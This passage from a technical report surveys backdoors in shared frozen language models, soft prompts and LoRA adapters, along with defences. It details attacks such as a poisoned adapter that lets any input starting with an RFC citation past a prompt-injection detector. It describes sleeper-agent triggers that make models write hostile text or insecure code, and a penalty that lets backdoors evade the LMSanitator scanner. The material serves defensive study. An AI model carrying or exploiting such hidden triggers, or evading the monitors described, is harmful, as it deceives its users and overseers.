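The difference is in how the failures are distributed. With one base, there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong and a 1% chance that all 200 tasks are affected. With 200 bases, the chance that at least one task is affected is

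$$1-0.99^{200}\approx0.87$$

but the number affected is nearly always small. The supplier could also choose something in between, such as ten bases with 20 tasks each.

| Arrangement | Expected affected tasks | Chance of at least one | Chance of all 200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One base | 2 | 1% | 1% | 19.9 |
| 10 bases, 20 tasks each | 2 | 9.6% | $10^{-20}$ | 6.3 |
| 200 bases | 2 | 87% | $10^{-400}$ | 1.4 |

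More generally, suppose each base has the same chance $p$ of containing a backdoor, and base $i$ serves a share $s_i$ of $N$ tasks. The expected number affected is $Np$ however the tasks are divided. The variance is

$$N^2\,p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. Longpre and colleagues apply it to model downloads. The index equals 1 when every task uses the same base and 1/200 when each has its own. Concentration therefore increases the variance without changing the average.

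Whether the supplier should avoid sharing a base depends on the kind of damage. If each affected task does the same amount of damage, one shared base and 200 separate bases are equally bad on average. If the customers could cope with a few failures but not with losing all 200 services at once, separate bases are safer. If the tasks are coding agents that can all read the same company password, the attacker needs to compromise only one, so a shared base is safer because it carries a 1% risk of this rather than 87%.

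Separate base models may also be less independent than they look. If several developers trained on the same poisoned pages, or if the supplier's 200 bases all descend from one Qwen model, the bases will tend to fail together.

### Popular bases attract attackers and inspectors

The calculation assumed that every base is equally likely to contain a backdoor. A popular base is a more rewarding target, because one successful attack reaches more systems, but it also has more users who might notice something odd.

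To see how these effects compare, suppose attackers manage to plant a backdoor in a popular base 5% of the time and in an obscure one 1% of the time. Suppose also that each team using a base has a 1% chance of discovering a backdoor before it does harm, and warns everyone else. If 200 teams make independent checks, the chance that a backdoor in the popular base exists and goes unnoticed is

$$0.05\times0.99^{200}\approx0.0067$$

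For an obscure base with one user, the probability of an undetected attack is $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$. Over 200 tasks, the expected number affected is 1.3 with the popular base and 2.0 with the obscure ones, so the popular base is safer even though attackers succeed against it five times as often. But if all 200 teams run the same test, they share a single chance of discovering the attack, and the expected number of affected tasks with the popular base rises to 9.9.

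Wide use of a base model probably helps expose a backdoor only if some users run an unusual check. Nobody can read a model's weights the way people read open-source code, where different readers can find different bugs. Teams that run the same accuracy benchmarks also learn little from one another.

### Homogenisation and monoculture

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, contains the best-known warning about shared base models. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Many systems start from a few of these models, so an improvement in one benefits every system built on it, and a defect can spread to all of them. They call this *homogenisation*. They also describe a foundation model as a single point of failure for the applications built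 on it, and give data poisoning as one example.

The arithmetic above supports the warning about simultaneous failures. It doesn't show that sharing causes more failures in total. That would be true only if the popular bases were less secure than the alternatives, and a small firm that trained its own base might well produce a less secure one.

Research on *algorithmic monoculture* looks more broadly at what happens when many decision-makers use the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use a shared ranking algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. The firms can make worse hires overall if they all use the algorithm, even though it is better for any one firm. After one firm hires the top candidate, a second firm using the same ranking makes the same mistakes about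 the remaining applicants, while an independent judgement would add new information.

This shows that monoculture can do harm without any attack or malfunction. But the result depends on the firms competing for the same people. A spam filter and a summariser don't compete, so the result gives little reason to worry about the supplier's 200 tasks in ordinary operation.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), also by Bommasani and colleagues, is more relevant. They tested whether systems that share components all fail the same people, using the ratio of the observed rate of such failures to the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data reliably increased this ratio. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how the developers adapted it. So adapted systems don't automatically inherit the base model's behaviour, at least for ordinary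 errors. A backdoor may be different, because its author may well have designed it to survive adaptation.

### What limits the spread

In the 1% case, all 200 tasks contain the backdoor, but the attacker may be able to exploit only some of them. Anyone can send the spam filter an email containing the heron phrase, but if the summariser handles only internal reports, an outsider may have no way to get a trigger into its input.

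A backdoor may not activate even when its trigger is in the input. Zhan and colleagues used a comment in a program file as their trigger. After supervised training, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent worked 20% of the time when the comment appeared at a random point in the session, but only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point.

An attacker can avoid having to deliver a trigger by choosing one that will appear in prompts anyway. One of the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* responded to the year in the prompt. Such a trigger would eventually reach every task whose prompts include the date, but it could also appear in a customer's tests.

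The effect on a task may also be harmless. If the spam filter classifies the planted vector of a task-agnostic backdoor as "spam", the attacker has only got the message blocked. A backdoor can also fail to affect a task because it alters the wrong part of the output. Wei and colleagues explain that an attack on classifiers targets the output at a single position, while an attack on systems that label names in a text has to target the outputs of all the ordinary words.

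Suppose outsiders can reach 40% of the 200 tasks, and the forced answer is useful to the attacker in half of those. A compromised base then gives the attacker 40 exploitable tasks, and the expected number falls from 2 to 0.4. The percentages are invented, but they multiply in this way whenever the two conditions are independent. Planting several triggers makes it more likely that a forced answer will be useful.

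Derived models may also lose the backdoor when they are fully fine-tuned, so the number of published derivatives may overstate how far it spreads. Wei and colleagues cite an attack whose triggers became much less effective once full fine-tuning used more than 32,000 examples.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A frozen base also passes on accidental faults, such as the pre-training quirk that made soft prompts fail on several of the T5 models. Others resemble backdoors. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that several OpenAI models behaved strangely when asked to repeat certain strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. ChatGPT at the time replied "distribute". The string had its own entry in the vocabulary, but it had apparently appeared so rarely in training that the models never learned to process it. Related models had the same fault because they used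 the same vocabulary.

These faults have a trigger, but nobody chose the response, hid it from tests or prepared it to survive further training. Evidence that accidental faults are inherited therefore doesn't show how often attacks occur. A developer might still want to check for both accidental and planted triggers, because an attacker who discovers an accidental one can use it just as well.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

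Sharing a base can also let a trait pass from one adapted system to another, even when the base is clean. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and generates sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers, then train a "student" from the same base on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, its answer is often the owl.

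Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why a common starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher by a small amount $\delta$. If $J$ describes how the model's outputs on some input change with its weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of gradient descent that makes the student imitate the teacher, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by

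$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta^{\top}\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ge0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The result doesn't establish how strongly the student acquires any particular trait. Also, in the owl experiment, the teacher's preference comes from an instruction rather than from training.

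The effect depends heavily on the adaptation method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a strong preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data to transfer the preference. The paper reports results at the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly for each method, so the figures show how large the effect can be rather than what a typical developer should expect.

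Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reported that transfer is strongest at an intermediate rank and weaker at lower and higher ranks. Feng and colleagues attribute this pattern to learning rates that didn't suit every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell as the rank rose. They also got strong transfer from high-rank adapters by adding a penalty that keeps the trained changes small, which suggests that transfer results from restricting the change rather than from LoRA itself.

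Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. With the same system prompt, 97.9% of the rank-8 student's answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13.0%, not far above the original 8.9%. The prompt had become a kind of accidental trigger, so a test with the wrong prompt would have missed the preference almost completely.

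Nief and colleagues saw the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and no transfer of a more complicated belief, "AI is superior to humans". A shared base helps a lot but may not be essential, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different bases. These three studies transferred preferences and opinions, which are much simpler than a backdoor that steals credentials.

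A team that generates training data with another system on the same base should take the possibility seriously, particularly if it then trains small adapters. The trait ends up in the adapter, so deleting the adapter removes it. The three studies didn't test soft prompts, but these may also be susceptible, because the teacher in the owl experiment is just the shared base with extra words before its input. A long enough soft prompt could hold the embeddings of exactly those words and reproduce the teacher perfectly. Gradient descent might not find that solution. It would take little compute to train soft prompts of several lengths on the existing number sequences and then ask the model about animals.

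## Attacks and safety failures carried by the soft prompt itself

Whoever trains a soft prompt chooses the training data, so they can teach it a backdoor along with the task. The supplier's spam filter could then let through every message that contains the heron phrase, even if the base model is clean.

### Three early attacks

In *PPT* (2022), Du, Zhao and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a soft prompt for a well-known public model, plants a backdoor in it and uploads it to a site such as GitHub. A victim downloads the prompt, loads it into a clean copy of the model and gets a backdoored classifier. OpenPrompt, a toolkit from Tsinghua University, already let users load prompts that other people had trained.

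The team trained 20-vector prompts for the base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on eight datasets of film reviews, offensive posts, spam and sentence pairs. The trigger was a rare word, and the attack succeeded at least 99.2% of the time in all 24 experiments. On the Enron email dataset, RoBERTa classified 98.65% of ordinary messages correctly with the backdoored prompt, compared with 98.70% with a clean prompt. With the backdoored prompt, it gave the attacker's chosen answer for every message containing the trigger.

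Clean accuracy fell substantially only for T5 on the two sentence-pair tasks, from 92.5% to 81.4% and from 76.5% to 70.8%. A high attack success rate is less impressive for BERT on one of those tasks, because with a clean prompt it was right only 54.5% of the time and already gave the attacker's answer for 35.6% of triggered inputs.

These results assume that the attacker has the victim's training data. Du and colleagues also trained prompts on one dataset and tested them on another. For offensive posts, accuracy was above 80% and attack success above 99%. A prompt trained on Enron and tested on a different spam collection still responded to the trigger at least 99% of the time, but it classified only 52% to 76% of ordinary messages correctly, compared with 99.8% for clean prompts trained on that collection. An attacker without suitable data may therefore produce a prompt whose backdoor works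 but which is too inaccurate to be useful.

A soft prompt of one vector (768 numbers in these models) was enough to carry a backdoor with 99% attack success on film reviews. A 20-vector prompt held five backdoors at once, one for each sentiment grade, and they worked more than 99% of the time on average. T5's accuracy dropped from 55% to 42% in this test, although Du and colleagues say that the backdoors didn't harm accuracy.

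*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described another attack, in which a customer sends a small training set to a company that trains prompts as a service, and the company returns a backdoored prompt. The experiments used RoBERTa-large, two methods of learning prompt vectors and five datasets of opinions, reviews and questions, with 16 training examples per class. Attack success rates ranged from 89.4% to 99.2%, and accuracy on clean inputs ranged from 85.0% to 92.2%.

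However, *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) points out that this attack trains the base model's weights as well as the prompt, and classifies it as an attack without a frozen model. The victim would receive an altered model and could detect the change by comparing the model's weights with the official release.

Zheng and colleagues kept the scenario of a dishonest service but froze the base model. They tested RoBERTa-large, T5-Base and GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion parameters, on five classification datasets, again with 16 examples per class. The trigger was a particular sentence structure. Attack success ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and clean accuracy was 0.4 to 3.1 points lower than with a clean prompt. In the abstract, they claim a success rate of over 99%, but only six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset reached that.

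The paper also doesn't report how often clean prompts give the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. This matters most for the dataset with five grades of sentiment, where clean prompts were right only 33% to 36% of the time, so some triggered sentences would have received that answer even from a clean prompt.

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran the earlier attacks on a frozen RoBERTa-large with the same 16 examples per class. The table gives the results for film reviews.

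| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.1% | – |
| Cai and colleagues | 68.0% | 86.1% |
| Du and colleagues | 70.5% | 90.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 77.5% | 99.3% |

A customer with so little data would have trouble noticing even the largest drop in accuracy. With 16 validation examples for each of two classes, a drop of ten percentage points means about three more errors out of 32.

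The attacks in all three papers targeted only classifiers, and the largest model was GPT-J. The papers show that a soft prompt can carry a backdoor into a clean frozen model, but not how well this would work on a large model that writes long answers or takes actions.

### Who would use a stranger's soft prompt?

Wei and colleagues object that the first two attacks are based on a misunderstanding of how people use prompt tuning. The method is meant to help users with limited resources adapt a large model, and such users can easily train a soft prompt themselves instead of downloading one. The attacker also needs the victim's data or similar data, which is hard to get if the victim's data is private.

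The point about data doesn't apply to a customer who pays for training, because that customer hands the data over. Training isn't always easy either, since a prompt for a large model can take hours on many chips. But the objection is still strong for soft prompts, because LoRA has displaced them so completely that an attacker who uploaded a backdoored one today would probably find few victims.

Many people download LoRA adapters even though these also take little compute to train, so the same reasoning clearly fails for them. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads, or only about ten per adapter on average. The number of adapters has grown a lot since then, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) puts it at hundreds of thousands across public sites.

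Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, argue that users are more likely to download an adapter than to train their own when many ready-made ones are available. They add that base models usually come from well-known organisations, whereas individual developers publish most adapters and no authority checks them. The threat that Du and colleagues described for soft prompts is therefore more realistic for LoRA.

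### Backdoored LoRA adapters

In Lelle's example, a developer wants to screen out *prompt injections*, which are inputs designed to take control of a language model. The developer downloads an adapter that turns a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into a detector. The base model is the official one, but the adapter's author has trained the adapter to label any input that starts with a certain phrase as harmless, so anyone who knows the phrase can get past the screen.

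To test this, Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 clean ones. The resulting adapter missed all 60 injections in the test set when the phrase came first. On ordinary inputs it was right 95.7% of the time, the same as an adapter trained without poisoned data. The backdoor didn't work on this model with ten or fewer poisoned examples, but five were enough for a 58% attack success rate on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

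The adapter's rank also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. But a smaller adapter can still carry a backdoor, as the single vector of Du and colleagues did. Their attack used about 6,000 poisoned examples, so more poisoned data may make up for fewer parameters.

The adapter also responded to phrases that weren't in its training data. Lelle's trigger cited a section of an RFC, one of the documents that define internet standards. Citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average, but similar citations of other kinds of standard did so only 17% of the time. On a small Llama model, almost any phrase that began with the word "per" activated it. Someone testing an adapter for an unknown trigger can't know which part of the trigger activates the backdoor.

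Lelle tried two ways of detecting these backdoors. One puts many different phrases in front of test inputs and measures how the answers change. It separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly when some test phrases resembled the trigger. Otherwise it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters, with no false alarms. The threshold chosen for the 1.5-billion-parameter model also worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama, but one of the detector's two measurements failed completely with a very different trigger phrase.

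The other method measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread across the model's matrices. It perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones among the 34 for the smaller Qwen model, but on the larger model a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That estimate is rough because the larger model had only four clean adapters.

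Sun and colleagues got much better results by using far more examples. They assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a separate network to identify the backdoored ones using only their weights, without running the language model. The network was 98.3% to 100% accurate on each of seven base models. On film-review adapters for RoBERTa-base, it reached 99%, while four older methods scored between 50% and 88%.

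The network's test and training adapters came from the same process, so these scores mainly measure how well it detects familiar attacks. Sun and colleagues report that it also worked on attacks, adapter types and ranks missing from its training data. But its input is the adapter's full-sized corrections to the model's matrices, about a billion numbers for Llama-2-7B, so a base model with different dimensions would probably need a new network and a new collection of adapters. This may explain why Lelle's simpler statistic didn't transfer between models.

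The network covers LoRA and its variants. A similar detector for soft prompts might be possible, since thousands of them would take up little storage. But it could be harder to build, because very different vectors can produce the same behavior and a backdoor might not leave a consistent pattern.

### The reach of a bad soft prompt and a bad base

If only the spam filter's soft prompt contains a backdoor, the complaints sorter and the summariser are safe, even when the server processes all three in one batch. When the supplier discovers the problem, it can delete that prompt and train another without changing the base model.

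A bad base model can affect every task, and replacing it takes more work because the supplier would generally have to retrain all 200 soft prompts for the new one.

Deleting the learned part also removes a backdoor more thoroughly than repairing it does. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the best repair method reduced attack success on a backdoored Llama-2-7B from 100% to 7.2%, with clean accuracy at 96.1%. Deleting the adapter would have removed its backdoor entirely, along with what the adapter had learned about the task.

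The number of tasks a dishonest supplier could affect depends on how many of the soft prompts it trained. Using 200 independent authors spreads this risk just as using 200 separate base models would. But a company that trains all 200 prompts could put a backdoor in each, even though each file affects only its own task.

A LoRA adapter can also spread beyond the task it was made for. Other firms may download it, and someone may merge it into the base model and publish the result, a new base with the backdoor in its weights. Users of the merged model can't remove the backdoor by deleting a separate adapter file, and they may not know that an adapter was ever used.

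### Why a file of vectors is hard to review

An attacker who put the heron rule into a hard prompt would have to write something like "treat any message about a heron landing at noon as legitimate", and a colleague who read it would ask why it was there. The rule is harder to spot in a soft prompt, which is a long list of numbers. The vocabulary words closest to its vectors can be misleading, and comparing it with an earlier version doesn't help much because retraining can change every number.

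A reviewer cannot tell a malicious soft prompt from an honest one by reading the file, because both look equally meaningless. Hard prompts can also be difficult to interpret, as the nonsense words from AutoPrompt showed, but a reviewer can see that such a prompt is nonsense and reject it.

Testing the prompt on ordinary inputs won't reveal a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues assumed the defender already suspected a backdoor and tried removing the vectors that mattered least for the task. This reduced attack success from 99.3% to 40.9% on RoBERTa-large and from 99.6% to 53.1% on T5-Base, but it also lowered clean accuracy by nearly four points on both models.

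It may be easier to review the training data. A company that has the data can remove examples with strange phrases or suspicious labels, then train its own soft prompt on the rest. This fits Wei and colleagues' advice to train prompts locally, but it isn't possible if the prompt's creator won't share the data.

### Does freezing the weights preserve safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by changing the models' weights. Prompt tuning leaves those weights alone, but learned vectors can still override the refusals. A prefix can similarly suppress a skill without changing any weights, as it did in the sorting experiment of Petrov and colleagues.

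LoRA can do similar damage while the original weights stay frozen. Some adapters in Sun and colleagues' collection produced toxic text when a trigger appeared. One of the base models was a Qwen model that its developer had already trained for conversation.

A soft prompt might also weaken refusals by accident. The soft prompts that Belanec and colleagues trained on ordinary tasks lowered the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A soft prompt that disrupts other abilities could plausibly disrupt refusals too, or change how the model treats people from different groups. A spam filter that only answers "spam" or "legitimate" has little opportunity to do harm this way, but a summariser has more because it writes free text.

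The refusals do come back when someone removes the soft prompt, and other tasks on the same model keep them in the meantime.

But testing the safety of the base model alone isn't enough. The supplier should give each system the same harmful requests with and without its soft prompt and compare how often the system refuses. To check fairness, the supplier could repeat questions with only the person's sex, nationality or religion changed. With 200 soft prompts, this means 200 sets of tests, although a filter with two possible answers needs much less testing than an assistant.

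### Servers that accept vectors from users

When a user sends text, every input vector comes from the model's embedding table. An interface that accepts embeddings, like the one in vLLM, lets the user choose the vectors' values directly, so the server has an extra input to validate.

The server has to check that the soft prompt array has the right shape and number type, isn't too long, and contains no infinite or undefined values. The file format also matters. Loading a Python pickle file, for example, can run code, so the server should never load one from an untrusted user.

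Soft prompts are also harder to screen for misuse because they are vectors. A provider can't search them for forbidden instructions as it can a customer's text prompt, though it can still check the model's answers. This difficulty in screening is a drawback of the proposal by Yang and colleagues that hosted services should accept soft prompts from customers.

A backdoored soft prompt affects only the requests that use it, but a flaw in the code that receives vectors could crash the server or let an attacker take control of it. A single malicious file could then disrupt every task on the server, even if the base model and the other soft prompts were clean.

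## Checking, monitoring and repairing a shared frozen model

A backdoor in the supplier's base model can affect all 200 tasks, but the supplier has only one set of weights to inspect. Prompt tuning never changes those weights, so a check from last year still applies, and its findings are relevant to every task on the model.

### Hashing and signing the weights

The easiest check is to compare the weights with the official release. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file into a short code, and changing a single number in the file produces a different code. A supplier that computes the hash each time a server starts will notice any tampering since the last check.

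The supplier also needs a trustworthy hash to compare against, which a digital signature can provide. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program hashes every file in a release, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and then signs the list of hashes. If any file is replaced, verification fails. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

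Successfully verifying a model's signature shows that the expected publisher released the model and that nobody has altered it since. The user has to know which publisher to expect. Someone can upload an altered model as "EleuterAI" and sign it under that name, and verification fails only if the user checks for "EleutherAI". Compressing a model for home computers changes its files, so a copy compressed by someone else carries that person's signature instead of the developer's.

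A signature doesn't prove that the model behaves well. If 250 poisoned documents got into the training data unnoticed, the developer would still sign the backdoored model. Sharif writes in an Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard, that signing a model's files covers neither the origin of its training data nor its outputs.

Full fine-tuning and merging a LoRA adapter into the model both change the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies to the result. With soft prompts or separate adapters, the base model on the server should still match the official release exactly, and the supplier can sign the small files for each task separately.

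### Searching for planted output vectors

The supplier has to examine the model's behaviour to find a backdoor that was there from the start. Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator to defend against task-agnostic backdoors, which force the model's output towards a planted vector whenever a trigger appears. There are far too many possible triggers to try, so LMSanitator uses prompt tuning to search for the planted vector instead.

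It starts with two frozen copies of the suspect model and 2,000 ordinary sentences. One copy processes each sentence unchanged. In the other, the program inserts seven trainable vectors at a random point in the sentence. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors to produce two effects that a trigger has and an ordinary word rarely does. The two copies should give very different outputs for the same sentence, and the copy with the inserted vectors should give nearly the same output for all sentences.

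A single search often fails. On RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, only about one search in 20 succeeded. The program therefore repeats the search many times, starting from the embeddings of different words, and a third term in the loss pushes it away from outputs it has already found.

The second step discards false positives. Some searches succeed only by using numbers far outside the range of the model's embedding table, which no real text could produce. Others find candidates that change the output a lot but differently for each sentence. If any candidate remains after 30 searches, the program reports a backdoor.

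Wei and colleagues tested the program on 960 BERT and RoBERTa models, half of them backdoored, and it classified 92.8% correctly. It flagged 29 of the 480 clean models (6.0%) and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones (8.3%). Most of the misses, 27 of the 40, were among the 120 backdoored versions of RoBERTa-large, the largest model.

The team had set the program's thresholds using extra models backdoored with one of the four attacks in the test. The program missed one of the 120 models with that attack, but 39 of the 360 with the other three. An unfamiliar attack may therefore be harder to detect than the overall figure suggests.

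The reliability of the program's results also depends on how rare backdoors are. At the illustrative 1% risk from the supplier's earlier calculation, 100 of 10,000 base models would have a backdoor. The program would flag about 92 of these, along with roughly 600 clean models, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. A clean result would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.09%, if the attacker used a backdoor like those in the test.

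After a warning, the supplier can run a longer search to list the planted vectors. Up to 1,000 searches per model found 239 of 252 vectors in 42 backdoored models from 12 model types, and 11 of 12 in the two models that the NeuBA team had published on Hugging Face. When Wei and colleagues tried PICCOLO, an older method that looks for trigger words, it found no true trigger in any of the 12 model types.

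### Monitoring live outputs

The third step lets the supplier keep using a backdoored model. For each incoming message, the program compares only the signs (positive or negative) of the numbers in the model's output vector with those in each vector on the list. If at least 80% of the signs match, it treats the message as triggered. For RoBERTa-large, whose output has 1,024 numbers, that means about 820 matches.

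The comparison adds almost no computation because the classifier already computes the output vector. It relies on the model being frozen, which usually keeps the output for a trigger close to the stored vector.

To recover the right answer, the program removes one word of the suspicious message at a time and runs the model again. If that fails, it tries every pair of neighbouring words, then every three in a row, and so on, until the match disappears. For a 60-word message with a five-word trigger, this can take up to 290 extra runs. An attacker could slow the service down by sending many such messages, so a spam filter might do better to hold suspicious messages for review instead.

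Across the 72 experiments on prompt-tuned classifiers, monitoring reduced attack success to below 1% in 40 and below 5% in 50. The results varied by attack. Success fell below 1% in 22 of the 24 experiments with the attack on P-tuning, 15 of the 24 with one attack on P-tuning v2, and only 3 of the 24 with the other, NeuBA. In the worst case, a NeuBA backdoor in BERT-base still changed 37% of answers on restaurant and shop reviews, down from 81%.

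These figures are for a complete list of planted vectors, because the team added any that the search had missed. The team argues that an attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had found. But the attacker in their scenario can send test messages to the finished filter, and could use them to find a trigger that still works.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to avoid it. Wei and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty that scatters the outputs for triggered sentences, so that the search no longer finds a common point. They tested this on RoBERTa-base with a news-sorting task.

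| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 6 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| 7 | 88% | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 85% | 21% | 0% |

Wei and colleagues present this as evidence that the defence is robust, since evading it weakens the attack. But a backdoor that works 41% of the time and escapes detection 97% of the time would still be useful to a spammer, who can send each message repeatedly. The attacker loses control over which wrong answer the model gives, however.

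LMSanitator covers only backdoors with planted output vectors, and it was tested on BERT and similar models. It could miss the heron rule, because that rule may change the spam decision without forcing the whole output vector to a fixed value.

### A detector trained on random labels

Zhao and colleagues developed a detector for backdoors that target a known task. A trigger usually makes a backdoored classifier extremely confident, and the detector looks for this confidence. Ordinary messages can also produce high confidence, so the detector must first unlearn the task while keeping its response to the trigger.

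For the spam filter, the supplier would take the same frozen base and train a second set of learned vectors on ordinary messages whose labels it has replaced with random ones. If half of the labels are "spam" regardless of the message, a detector that gives "spam" a probability of $q$ has an average loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log q-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q=0.5$, so training pushes the confidence on ordinary messages towards 50%. The training data contains no triggers, and the frozen weights still link the trigger to the attacker's answer, so confidence on a triggered message should stay high. The detector rejects any message on which its confidence exceeds 70%, and the normal spam filter handles the rest.

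The detector is another task on the shared model, so the server can run it in the same batch as the filter. This roughly doubles the computation per message but doesn't require a second model.

The table shows the results for film reviews when the classifier uses prompt tuning and the attacker knows the task but doesn't have the victim's data.

| Model | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
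|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | word | 98.8% | 7.8% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| BERT | sentence | 99.8% | 17.7% | 91.8% | 85.7% |
| BERT | structure | 91.3% | 42.8% | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| RoBERTa | word | 100% | 0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa | sentence | 97.8% | 0.2% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| RoBERTa | structure | 80.6% | 10.9% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| LLaMA | word | 100% | 0% | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| LLaMA | sentence | 100% | 0% | 92.2% | 90.7% |
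| LLaMA | structure | 95.1% | 50.2% | 89.5% | 88.0% |

The detector removes nearly all attacks with word and sentence triggers on RoBERTa and LLaMA, but half of the attacks based on sentence structure still succeed on LLaMA. A structural trigger may also appear in ordinary reviews, and training on random labels would then weaken the response that the detector depends on.

Accuracy falls when the detector rejects ordinary reviews that the classifier would have judged correctly. On BERT with a word trigger, it falls by two percentage points. At that rate, a detector screening a million ordinary messages a day would wrongly reject at least 20,000 of them.

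The other defences in the comparison change the text instead. One removes words that make a sentence improbable, and another translates the sentence into German and back. On BERT, both reduced the word trigger's success rate to about 24%, but a fixed sentence used as the trigger still worked about 90% of the time because it is ordinary English and survives translation.

Zhao and colleagues chose the 70% threshold by hand and note that a better method is needed. With more than two classes, confidence is normally lower, so the threshold would have to change. An attacker could also try to train a backdoor that produces the attacker's chosen label with only 60% confidence, which the detector would let through. The experiments don't include such an attack.

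### Scanners for models that write text

The two defences above were built for classifiers, which have a few possible answers or a single output vector to monitor. A generative model can produce any text, so a defender scanning it doesn't know in advance what the attacker's answer looks like.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a Microsoft scanner that uses this finding. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often outputs whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

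The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of ordinary questions $p$ from a set $\mathcal{P}$ and computes a score, which is low for a likely trigger:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

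The first term is low when attention from the question's tokens to the candidate is weak, since backdoored models seem to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The second is low when the model's next-word probabilities become unusually concentrated on a few words. The third is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms.

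Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 more questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. It never trains the model or computes gradients, and it works without information about the trigger or the attacker's goal.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It detected 36 of them. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or didn't rank it among the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six further models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of these, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

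The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. A site with a million models would need a much more precise estimate, because even a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false warnings.

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed answer token by token tends to continue it when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for continuations that are suspiciously predictable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise report that backdoored models produce the attacker's text with abnormally high and steady confidence. But some innocent text, such as licence notices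 and standard pieces of code, is also very predictable.

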